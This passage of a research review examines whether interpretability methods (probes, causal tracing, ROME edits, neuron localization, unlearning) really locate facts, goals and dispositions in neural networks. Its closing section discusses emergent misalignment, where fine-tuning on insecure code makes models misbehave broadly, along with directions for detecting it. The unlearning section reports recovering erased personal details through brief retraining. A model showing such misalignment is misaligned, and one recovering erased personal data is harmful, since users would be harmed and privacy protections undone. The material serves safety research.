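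A causal match can therefore remain perfect after a change that destroys the locations. To allow non-linear maps, a researcher could first choose the blocks on independent grounds and then allow non-linearity only within them. A RevNet applied to a whole layer can mix all the blocks together.

### When several explanations fit

Even a map restricted to individual neurons may not give a unique answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

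"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" uses two strategies to explain how a network computes XOR. The first starts with the network and lists every subnetwork that computes XOR by itself, along with every consistent way to interpret its neurons as logic gates. It found 85 subnetworks, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for sets of neurons that match its intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent. It found 159 ways to map just two algorithms onto the network.

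As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one valid placement. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, possibly because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off at four gates.

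These counts make the disagreement look worse than it is. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all the results of the second strategy. The test rejected all but 4 of the 56 candidate formulas for XOR, and those 4 fit the network in 12 placements. Two of the four formulas use the same neurons and differ only in whether a given value means "true" or "false". The other two add a logically redundant step in the second hidden layer.

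Much of the remaining variety comes from two neurons that both separate "neither input is true" from "at least one is", so either can fill that role. The network itself is redundant here, so an accurate answer has to include both neurons. Claiming that the distinction is only in one of them would be wrong even with an IIA of 100 percent.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation used to predict or control behaviour may not have to be unique. A claim about where a representation is located usually has to meet a higher standard, because it should cover every copy of that representation.

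### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat explanations of networks as statistical estimates. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported brain activity related to the people's emotions because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

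In this framework, an explanation e predicts the answers to questions about a network N, such as what it would output if one neuron took its value from another input. Its average error is

L(e) = E[D(q(N), Sₑ(q))]

where q(N) is the true answer to question q, Sₑ(q) is the answer that the explanation predicts, and D measures the difference. E averages over whatever questions the researcher has chosen. IIA is 1 − L(e) if the questions are interchange interventions, all equally likely, and every wrong prediction counts as 1. An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest error among the candidates.

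The paper's smallest example is a network that copies its input X to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Each explanation keeps some components and sets the rest to zero.

| Components kept | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

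On ordinary inputs, A alone, B alone and the pair all fit perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation would rule out the pair, which is the correct one, and leave A and B tied. Setting A and B separately shows that the pair is correct, because only the pair predicts every result.

Testing more interventions can rule out explanations that previously fit perfectly, and it never adds new ones, so more varied interventions help when a network has redundant mechanisms. When the problem is an overly flexible map, it is better to allow fewer candidate explanations. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the remaining candidates.

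### What a random network can rule out

The paper also proposes a test of whether the method of analysis could have produced a result by itself. Researchers repeat the whole analysis, including the training of any probe or alignment map, on B networks with the same architecture but random weights. They then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

At least 19 random networks are needed for p to reach 0.05. If every random network scores 100 percent, p is 1 no matter how well the trained network does. With flexible maps on the names task, random networks would score close to 100 percent whenever the training and test names overlap.

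*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to linear probes, with 100 random networks for each task.

| Information and model | Ordinary comparison | Comparison with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer beats guessing | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
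| Coordinates of places, Pythia-160m | Every layer beats guessing | The final layers are significantly better |

Random networks do well here because much of the information is already in the words. In the test on places, the researchers randomized the layers but kept the trained token vectors. The probe explained about 45 percent of the variation in coordinates before the first layer and still 38 percent after the last.

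If an alignment map scores higher on the trained network than on random ones, the inputs, the architecture and the search method don't account for the whole score, so training must have contributed something. But training might only have made the input easier to decode, rather than producing the variable in question. Several incompatible explanations could all score higher on the trained network than on the same random networks.

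Failing the control doesn't show that the information is absent or unused. A trained model can use the part-of-speech information in a word's initial vector, even if random layers would preserve it just as well.

The conclusion also depends on what researchers randomize. The misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP would probably outperform a control that uses a fully random GPT-2, because that network has no trained heads to read the position signal. Makelov and colleagues exposed the problem by randomizing only the MLP. To support a claim that one component represents a variable, researchers should therefore randomize that component and leave intact the parts that write and read the variable.

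## Whether a successful edit shows where something is stored

A successful edit does not by itself show where a network stores something, because several groups have found that editing elsewhere often works just as well. Researchers often change a network at one place, see the behaviour change as intended, and conclude that this place stored whatever produced the behaviour. That conclusion would be reasonable if the same edit failed everywhere else.

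### Causal tracing and ROME

The inference became popular through work on facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for facts with causal tracing, a form of denoising. They add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which lowers the probability of the correct answer. They then restore the original activations at one token, usually over several neighbouring layers, and measure how much of that probability returns. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give the example "The Space Needle is in the city of", where noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. On average, restoring MLP activations in early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject, had the largest effect.

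Meng and colleagues then rewrote facts with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It changes a single matrix W, the output weights of one MLP block. Let k be the activations of the block's neurons when the model reads "Eiffel Tower". ROME finds an output t that would make the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris", and changes the matrix so that k produces t:

W′ = W + abᵀ, with W′k = t

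For any activation vector x, the edit adds the fixed vector a, multiplied by the number b · x. Of the edits that meet the condition, ROME uses the one that should change the block's other outputs least.

The edits worked best at the subject's last token. Those in the middle layers most reliably carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated subjects unchanged. Causal tracing had identified the same token and layers, and Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that the MLP blocks there store the facts.

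### How well tracing predicts editing

Two averages can agree even if they have nothing to do with each other for any particular fact. Hase and colleagues therefore compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. For many of these, tracing pointed outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT usually make their edits. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and calculated a rewrite score:

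(p′ − p) / (1 − p)

Here p and p′ are the probabilities of the new, false answer before and after the edit. The average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. At most layers the correlation was close to zero.

| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
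|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These percentages may understate how well tracing predicts whether an edit succeeds. ROME nearly always succeeds except at the last layer, so most of the variance is probably between that layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to predict. ROME's high success rate at almost every layer is better evidence that a successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored.

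Hase and colleagues also ran experiments in which tracing had more chance to help, trying four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance in edit success, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most consistently when the edit had to make the model give the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses.

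Tracing correctly picked out the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues don't dismiss tracing, but they think it measures where activations carry a fact during an ordinary run, which differs from where a change to the weights can best override that fact.

### How an edit can work where nothing is stored

A toy example shows why ROME doesn't need to find the old fact. Suppose an MLP block has two neurons and W is all zeros, so the block stores nothing and its output is always zero. The neurons' activations x are (1, 2) for the Eiffel Tower and (2, −1) for the Colosseum. The edit adds abᵀ to W, with b = (0.2, 0.4). Since b · x is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum, the block now outputs a for the Eiffel Tower only. If a leads later layers to output "Rome", the edit succeeds. The edit therefore requires only an activation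 pattern that identifies the subject and a route from the block to the model's output.

Makelov and colleagues connected rank-one edits to subspace patching. Patching the neurons along a direction v changes the block's output by (v · xₛ − v · x)Wv, where xₛ is the activation vector on the source input. A rank-one edit changes it by (b · x)a. Each change is a fixed vector multiplied by a number computed from the activations. The patch has less freedom because v has length 1 and determines both how the number is computed and which vector it multiplies.

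They therefore allowed v to have any length and set xₛ to zero. The resulting intervention is exactly equivalent to a rank-one edit, though not necessarily to the one that ROME finds. To approximate a given ROME edit, they used

v = αW⁺a + u, where Wu = 0

W⁺a is the smallest activation pattern that W turns into a, and α is a scaling factor. The first term writes what ROME would write. The second term, u, is disconnected from the output, so it can be chosen freely to make v · x follow the number that ROME reads. In GPT-2 XL, this approximation closely matched ROME from layer 20 to layer 35. Without u, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. ROME can therefore succeed in the same way as a patch that activates a dormant direction, whether or not the layer normally helps to recall the fact.

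The equivalence also works in reverse. For any patch along one direction between two prompts, there is a rank-one edit that changes the MLP's output at the patched token in the same way. The edit also applies to every other token, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the model's predictions. They don't consider it a flaw for an edit to use a dormant pathway, since the purpose of editing is to change the model. The mistake is to treat the edited layer as the place where the fact was stored.

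### Truthfulness and random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is stored. They studied truthfulness, a much broader behaviour than recalling one fact, using Alpaca and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions.

Wang and Veitch began with an existing method called inference-time intervention (ITI). It trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model generates an answer, ITI shifts the output of each selected head along the difference between its average activations for true and false answers. They scored the resulting answers by multiplying their truthfulness by their informativeness.

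Editing the 16 heads chosen by probing worked much better than editing 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. This suggested that location matters, but the random heads may have received worse edits. ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the shift, so if a head's probe is inaccurate, its shift may be mostly noise.

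To make the comparison fairer, Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit at each location. They used preference fine-tuning, which trains a model to make the true answer in each pair more likely relative to the false one. In each layer, the edit adds the following vector to the residual stream:

(a · o) Σ Wₕbₕ

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and Wₕ is the matrix through which head h writes to the residual stream. Training adjusts a and bₕ. Setting bₕ to zero for some heads limits the edit to the others.

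| Heads edited | With ITI | With the optimized edit |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | No more truthful than with the 16 probed heads | Nearly perfect balance of truthful and informative answers |
| 16 with the best probes | Clear improvement | About as good as editing all heads |
| 16 at random | Often no noticeable effect | Often as good as the probed heads |
| 1 at random | – | 5 of 24 heads as good as editing all heads |

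None of the five heads where a single-head edit succeeded had an accurate probe. If the 24 heads are representative, about 200 heads in the model would work equally well.

The experiment shows that a place from which one can control a behaviour need not be the only such place, or even a special one. The probes could still read information about truthfulness from the 16 probed heads, and optimized edits to those heads were slightly better than edits to random heads at making the model favour true answers in a multiple-choice test. The experiment also doesn't show that truthfulness is spread over 200 heads, because an optimized edit may add a new mechanism instead of using an existing one. The results support the conclusion that successful edits can't locate truthfulness, but not Wang and Veitch's stronger suggestion that it may not be localizable at all.

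The single-head result is also limited by its design, because an edit that writes through one head may use information from other heads. Setting bₕ to zero restricts where the edit writes, but the factor a · o can depend on all 32 heads in the layer. 19 of the 24 heads did not match the fully edited model, so heads aren't interchangeable, but they may differ in what they can write rather than in what they represent.

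To support a claim about location, researchers should compare the edit with edits of the same size at many other locations, and optimize all of them equally well, which may require different settings. Wang and Veitch needed a learning rate 20 times as high for one head as for all heads, so a single setting could have made some locations look worse than they were.

### Planted memories

Comparing locations is more informative when researchers already know where the information is stored. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) planted the information themselves. They took 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older text. For each sentence, they chose a random 1 or 0.1 percent of the MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' output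 weights until the model had memorized the sentence. They then checked how many of the chosen neurons each of five localization methods found.

A second test used passages that the models had memorized during ordinary training. Nobody knows where these are stored, so Chang and colleagues silenced the neurons that each method selected and measured how much of the passage the model could still reproduce. They chose silencing because it can only remove what the neurons contribute, whereas an edit trained by gradient descent can build a new route to the desired output. The success of silencing therefore depends more on choosing the right neurons.

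The table gives the results of both tests for Pythia-6.9B. In the first, each method selects 0.1 percent of the model's neurons, the same number that Chang and colleagues trained. In the second, they silence 0.5 percent of the neurons in every layer except the lowest.

| How the method scores neurons | Planted neurons found | Fall in accuracy on the target passage | Fall on other memorized passages |
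|---|---|---|---|
| Learned on/off switches (Hard Concrete) | 46.4% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Learned gradual weights (Slimming) | 48.5% | 48.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Accumulated gradients (integrated gradients) | 29.3% | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Size of the activation and output weights | 34.0% | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

All the methods do far better than chance, so a memorized passage depends on some neurons more than others. But none of them finds neurons that affect only one passage. In GPT-2 XL, silencing the neurons for one postal address also damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and the neurons for poems, Shakespeare and the Bible overlapped. Chang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the methods are too imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages.

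They also found that silencing a given number of neurons across many layers of GPT-2 XL erased a passage more effectively than silencing the same number in one layer. The exception was one of the lowest layers, where silencing neurons damaged all the memorized passages. Memorized text therefore seems to be spread over layers, even though relatively few neurons in each layer account for much of it.

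### Whether a single fact has a location

Unlike a memorized passage, a fact can be worded in many ways. If a fact has one location, its paraphrases should lead to the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this with "knowledge neurons", the MLP neurons to which a localization method attributes a fact. For each fact, they calculated the share of these neurons that appeared for more than one paraphrase. In Llama 3 8B, 77 percent of facts fell below their consistency threshold with all three methods tested. Even the facts above the threshold had average scores of 0.16 to 0.19.

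Chen and colleagues then erased facts by setting the corresponding output weights to zero. For the inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, erasing the neurons found with one wording had a success score of 0.34 on that wording but only 0.04 on paraphrases. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the paraphrase score to 0.40, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, and lowered the score for leaving unrelated facts intact from 0.90 to 0.50. They conclude that these neurons belong to a particular query, not to the fact, and that attention selects which of them the model uses.

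Some of the inconsistency may come from the localization methods. One of the three is based on integrated gradients, which found only 29 percent of the planted neurons in Pythia-6.9B. If two searches each found a random 30 percent of the right neurons, both would find only 9 percent of them, even if the fact was stored in the same place both times. Such errors don't easily explain why erasure affected the original wording so much more than the paraphrases, so wording probably does matter.

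Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, reached a similar conclusion with GPT-J. They wrote each of 1,000 facts in five ways, and none of three localization methods had an average overlap above 37.3 percent between the versions. They also repeated a standard check on knowledge neurons with random neurons for comparison:

| Intervention | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
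|---|---|---|
| Doubling activations raised the answer's probability | 85.1% of facts | 72.3% of facts |
| Setting activations to zero lowered it | 72.4% of facts | 82.6% of facts |

Given the last column, the first result is only weak evidence for localization, and the second is evidence against it. Both would look like good evidence for localization without that column. However, the table shows only the direction of each change, so knowledge neurons could still have larger effects.

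Huang and colleagues infer that whole capabilities have a location but single facts don't. For school maths problems, their own method found sets of neurons that overlapped by 96.42 percent. But this method averages each neuron's score over a whole dataset, which makes the scores more repeatable than those for one fact, so the contrast may partly reflect the amount of data. Low overlap shows that current methods can't reliably locate a single fact, but not that the fact has no location.

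### Unlearning in the planted region

Localized unlearning changes only the weights that seem to store the unwanted knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had two models unlearn facts about fictional authors, and compared three ways of choosing which weights to change with choosing them at random. In both models, the random choice gave the best balance between forgetting the target facts and retaining the rest.

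The localization methods might have identified the wrong weights, so Lee and colleagues trained knowledge into a known set of weights. They first trained a model on the facts it should keep, then taught it the facts to be forgotten by updating only a random 10 percent of the MLP neurons' output weights. They then applied four unlearning methods either to this region or to a different random 10 percent. The average balance between forgetting and retention, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by at most 0.007 between the regions, and no difference was statistically significant (all p > 0.3).

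Restoring the old weights in the planted region would have removed the new knowledge exactly. The unlearning methods were trained on the model's outputs, which did not directly reward restoring those weights. Lee and colleagues therefore trained each MLP layer to reproduce its output in the model that had never seen the unwanted facts. Training the other region still matched those outputs about as well as training the planted one.

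If an edit at one site clearly outperforms equally optimized edits elsewhere, that site probably has some special role. But the information may still be at a site even if editing there works no better, as it was in the planted region.

Comparing outputs may also miss the difference. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) warns that when researchers choose components by their effect on the output, someone may still be able to recover the knowledge another way. It therefore also considers the MLP layers that look up a fact before later components extract it.

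Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, tested how well unlearning lasts when the storage location is known. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and stored each group's details in a separate random 5 percent of most of the model's weights. Training on ordinary text still updated all the weights. They then tried to make the model forget the details of three groups.

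Precision here is the probability that an unlearning method changes a randomly chosen planted weight more than a randomly chosen weight elsewhere, using whichever of several measures of change most favours the method. A score of 0.5 means the method doesn't distinguish between them. In the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, suppressed email addresses almost as well as a method that was given the locations of the planted weights and could change only weights in the planted regions. But SimNPO's precision was only 0.515, against 0.915 for the informed method.

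The difference became clearer when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the email addresses. They briefly trained the models on questions about other people's details, then prompted the models 200 times about the people whose details were meant to have been removed. The informed method leaked the fewest addresses, but it was no more resistant than SimNPO to the recovery of phone numbers and driver's licence numbers.

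These results suggest that editing the right weights can make unlearning last longer, even if the immediate outputs look the same. But the informed method also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so location may not explain the whole difference. A direct test would apply the informed method's objective to an equal number of randomly chosen weights and then try to recover the details. Lee and colleagues compared locations in this way, but they measured what the models could still reproduce after unlearning, not what further training could bring back.

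## Measurements of goals and dispositions in trained networks

Facts and grammatical features are convenient to study because researchers know what the network should output. To study a goal, they first need situations in which different goals lead to different behaviour.

### A maze with two goals

Langosco and colleagues trained a small network to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for successful behaviour. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two places diverge. Using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork, they predicted whether the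 network would reach the cheese with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Its activations form grids called channels, each a rough map of the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations. Mini and colleagues visually identified 11 channels that are active where the cheese is.

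They then tested whether the network uses these channels by copying their activations from other mazes. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. In a further test on 30 mazes, they compared the 11 channels with 11 random ones and measured the average change in the probabilities of all moves:

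| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels have a larger effect when the cheese is in a random place. But 70 percent of their effect remains when the cheese hasn't moved, so they probably carry other information too. The effect is an average over every open square of the maze, and Mini and colleagues point out that many small changes can give the same average as a few decisive ones.

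Setting a single activation to a high value in one of the 11 cheese-tracking channels often sent the network to the corresponding place in the maze, but less reliably the further that place was from the route to the top right corner. The researchers scored this control by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead to a target, then averaging over all squares. In 13 × 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so they infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they didn't find. They call its goal representations "redundant, distributed, and retargetable".

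The evidence for redundancy is indirect. An activation set by hand only crudely copies the pattern that real cheese produces, which could explain some of the gap even if there are no other circuits. A more direct test would be to silence some of the channels and check whether the rest still guide the network. The representation is also distributed only across channels; within a channel it is about as local as possible, since changing one activation out of 32,768 can redirect the network.

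These channels seem to represent where the cheese is rather than the goal of reaching it. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the network's activations in a maze with cheese minus its activations in the same maze without cheese. Subtracting this vector often made the network behave as if there were no cheese. This also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Adding the vector did not make the network more likely to go to the cheese. If the vector represented how strongly the network pursues cheese, we would expect adding it to have an effect, and the position of the cheese to matter less.

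Even less is known about the unintended goal. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner draws the network there, but subtracting it doesn't make the network avoid the corner. This shows that an edit can strengthen the behaviour, but not where the network normally represents the goal.

### Plans in Sokoban

The cheese's location doesn't determine a route to it. Researchers have looked for planned routes in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. These networks are also convolutional, with three layers of 32 channels that run three times before each move. They are trained by reinforcement learning and have no built-in model of the game.

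Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which direction a box will next leave it and which direction the player will next enter it from. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the board, so they weren't simply computing the moves themselves. Probes that used the activations at a single square did almost as well as probes that also used the eight squares around it, and probes did about equally well in all three layers. The plan is therefore localized by position on the board but spread across the network's layers.

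To test whether the network uses the plan, they built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They tried to make it take the long route by adding the probes' directions to the activations, and compared this with adding random directions of similar length.

| Success at forcing the long route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
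| Player's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random directions succeeded surprisingly often, and their results had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points over five attempts, so a single random control could have been very misleading.

The player's route looks less important on harder levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained probes for several parts of the plan, then edited the activations to change what each probe predicted. The table shows each probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) and how often the network's behaviour changed to match the edit.

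| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Behaviour changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The next box is slightly easier to read than the player's direction, but editing it has no more effect than editing the direction. The next target, which comes closest to a goal, is the hardest to read, and editing it has the least effect. The low score for the player's direction doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Bush and colleagues used simple levels and repeated parts of their edit at every step.

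Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as "path channels", most of which represent movement in one direction. Erasing the values that the path channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. To control for the difference in group size, they also erased 37 random path channels, which still reduced the share by 41.3 percent. Four other networks trained from different starting points gave similar results.

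Each path channel is easy to interpret, but together they make up 61 percent of the channels, so by that count the plan is widely distributed. Editing the channels for box movement changed the network's action as intended in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for the probe on the same measure. The answer to all three questions about the plan is therefore yes: researchers can read it from these channels, the network uses it, and edits to it work.

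None of this locates the objective that makes the network prefer one plan to another. The 2024 study looked for a representation of how good each plan is and didn't find one. It concludes, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the best. The 2025 study suggests an alternative. The network's filters start paths at the boxes and targets, extend them square by square, and cut them back when they hit an obstacle. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled the network to solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. If these rules are enough to play well, the network may pursue its goal without representing it as a separate variable. The goal would then be implicit in the weights that start paths at the targets, and no probe could read it from the activations.

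### Goals and success in language models

A goal's location can be readable in one part of a language model but used in another. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid written as text. A non-linear probe applied to one middle layer, at three tokens at the end of the prompt, identified up to 75.7 percent of the cells correctly, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe in the same test. Even on 15 × 15 grids, the probe placed the goal within two steps of its true position on average.

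Arghal and colleagues then copied activations from a grid in which the goal or the player had moved. Copying them one layer at a time, at the tokens from which the probe had read the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they copied the activations in all layers at once, either at the grid's tokens or at the last token before the answer. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

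Later tokens receive information about the grid only from the states at the grid's own tokens, so copying those states in every layer is nearly the same as changing the grid. Copying the last token's states in every layer also copies the final state, from which the model computes its answer. Both patches should therefore work wherever the model represents the goal, so they are not evidence that the goal's location is spread over every layer. The experiment does show that a probe could read the goal's location at a site where a single-layer patch could not change the next move.

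Another candidate for something like an objective is an internal estimate of success. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict, before a model begins its answer, whether the answer will be correct. They then removed the inputs with the smallest probe weights. The probes' accuracy hardly fell even when fewer than 1 percent of the inputs remained, and they call the remaining inputs "value neurons". These are coordinates of the residual stream, which lack the independent justification for being treated as units that neurons inside an MLP block have. The test shows only that the small set is sufficient for the probe, since the removed inputs could carry the same information.

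Xu and colleagues tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model depends on these coordinates by setting the top 1 percent to zero in one layer and measuring the model's accuracy on maths problems. The figures are averages over four layers, and the intact model scores 75.2 percent.

| Coordinates set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random | 74.6% |
| Chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
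| Chosen by the size of their weights | 71.6% |
| Chosen by Wanda, a method for pruning networks | 65.8% |

These are good controls, and the difference is large. Removing value neurons in one layer also lowered accuracy on two other reasoning tests, by 40.2 and 16 points, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points. Xu and colleagues think this suggests that the coordinates may be specific to reward. But solving a maths problem takes many steps, and a small disturbance at each step could ruin the result while leaving a short factual answer intact. Xu and colleagues also warn that the value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. In one layer, zeroing the coordinates chosen by Wanda, a method unrelated to reward, lowered accuracy to 48.2 percent.

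Even if the coordinates represent expected success, that doesn't show that the model has an objective, because it may not use the estimate to choose its output. Researchers could test this by raising or lowering the estimate without damaging the rest of the state, and seeing whether the model abandons or keeps an approach to the problem.

### Where preference tuning makes its changes

Developers usually give language models their dispositions in a later stage of training, when they teach the model to produce answers people prefer. Researchers can compare the model before and after this stage by running both versions on the same text and copying activations from one to the other. An ordinary interchange intervention instead changes the input and keeps the weights the same.

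Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, used this method on the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, and measured how strongly the model favoured the preferred answer in 80 pairs. Copying the tuned model's activations at one layer into the base model had the largest effect in the middle layers, especially layer 8, and little effect in early or late layers. Copying noise or the base model's own activations had almost no effect. Chaudhury concludes that preference tuning works through a narrow range of middle layers.

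The experiment patches entire layers, and the late layers give a reason to doubt the conclusion. The state after the last layer almost determines the output, so copying it from the tuned model into the base model should reproduce nearly the whole effect of tuning. If the patches covered every token and those in late layers have little effect, tuning must have had little effect on this measure. A much larger effect at layer 8 would then exceed the total effect of tuning. The layer 8 effect might result from how the base model's later layers respond to states they never received in training, and it wouldn't show where the preference is.

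The other evidence is inconclusive. Chaudhury also tried to predict the size of the effect from how far the two models' activations differ at each layer. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, but it was −0.18, so a larger difference there predicted a smaller gain. Four directions at layer 9 reproduced the full effect. The text gives their share of the variance as about 15 percent, but the accompanying table appears to give 98.6 percent, and the result would be impressive only if the lower figure is correct. The experiment therefore supports the weaker claim that changing middle layers can affect the preference in this model.

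In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) divides the model more finely, into attention heads and MLP blocks, and checks whether a patch also changes behaviour on other subjects. Asiaee trained versions of Pythia-410M for maths, general knowledge and biomedical questions, and copied activations from these specialists into the original model. For general knowledge and biomedical questions, copying just five components recovered more than 90 percent of the improvement from copying all of them. In artificial networks with components planted at known locations, the method found most of the planted components, even when others had misleadingly large activations.

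A small set of late components could recover the improvement even if training made the important changes earlier in the model, because their activations already reflect those changes. Adding the separate scores of an early and a late component can therefore count one change twice, so Asiaee uses separate scores only to rank components and measures the chosen set directly.

Asiaee also trained small adapters, which add a limited number of trainable weights, at different places in the model. With the number of weights held equal, the adapters' performance did not depend only on whether they were near the components that patching had identified. This fits the finding that edits through randomly chosen heads can make a model more truthful. Improvement in these experiments meant a higher probability of the reference answer and its end marker, so some of it could come from learning the expected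 format. It reflects skill at answering questions, which is different from having a goal.

### Directions for misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is closer to a disposition than anything in the previous experiments, because it affects the model's behaviour across many subjects.

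The usual unit of measurement is a direction in the residual stream. For example, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) takes 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, averages the activations over the tokens of each answer, and subtracts one average from the other at every layer. The paper warns that the direction may also encode differences in content or style, so it uses the direction to trace the behaviour rather than to measure misalignment directly.

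*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied models from four families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, after training on insecure code. One direction in the final layer distinguished aligned from misaligned activations with 99.6 percent accuracy, and intervening along it substantially reduced the unwanted code. The intervention also affected behaviour on other subjects, though the paper tested this with only 12 prompts. Final-layer activations are weak evidence about the cause of the behaviour, because they already reflect the next token. A direction that separates insecure code from other text would look much the same whether or not the model had a misaligned goal.

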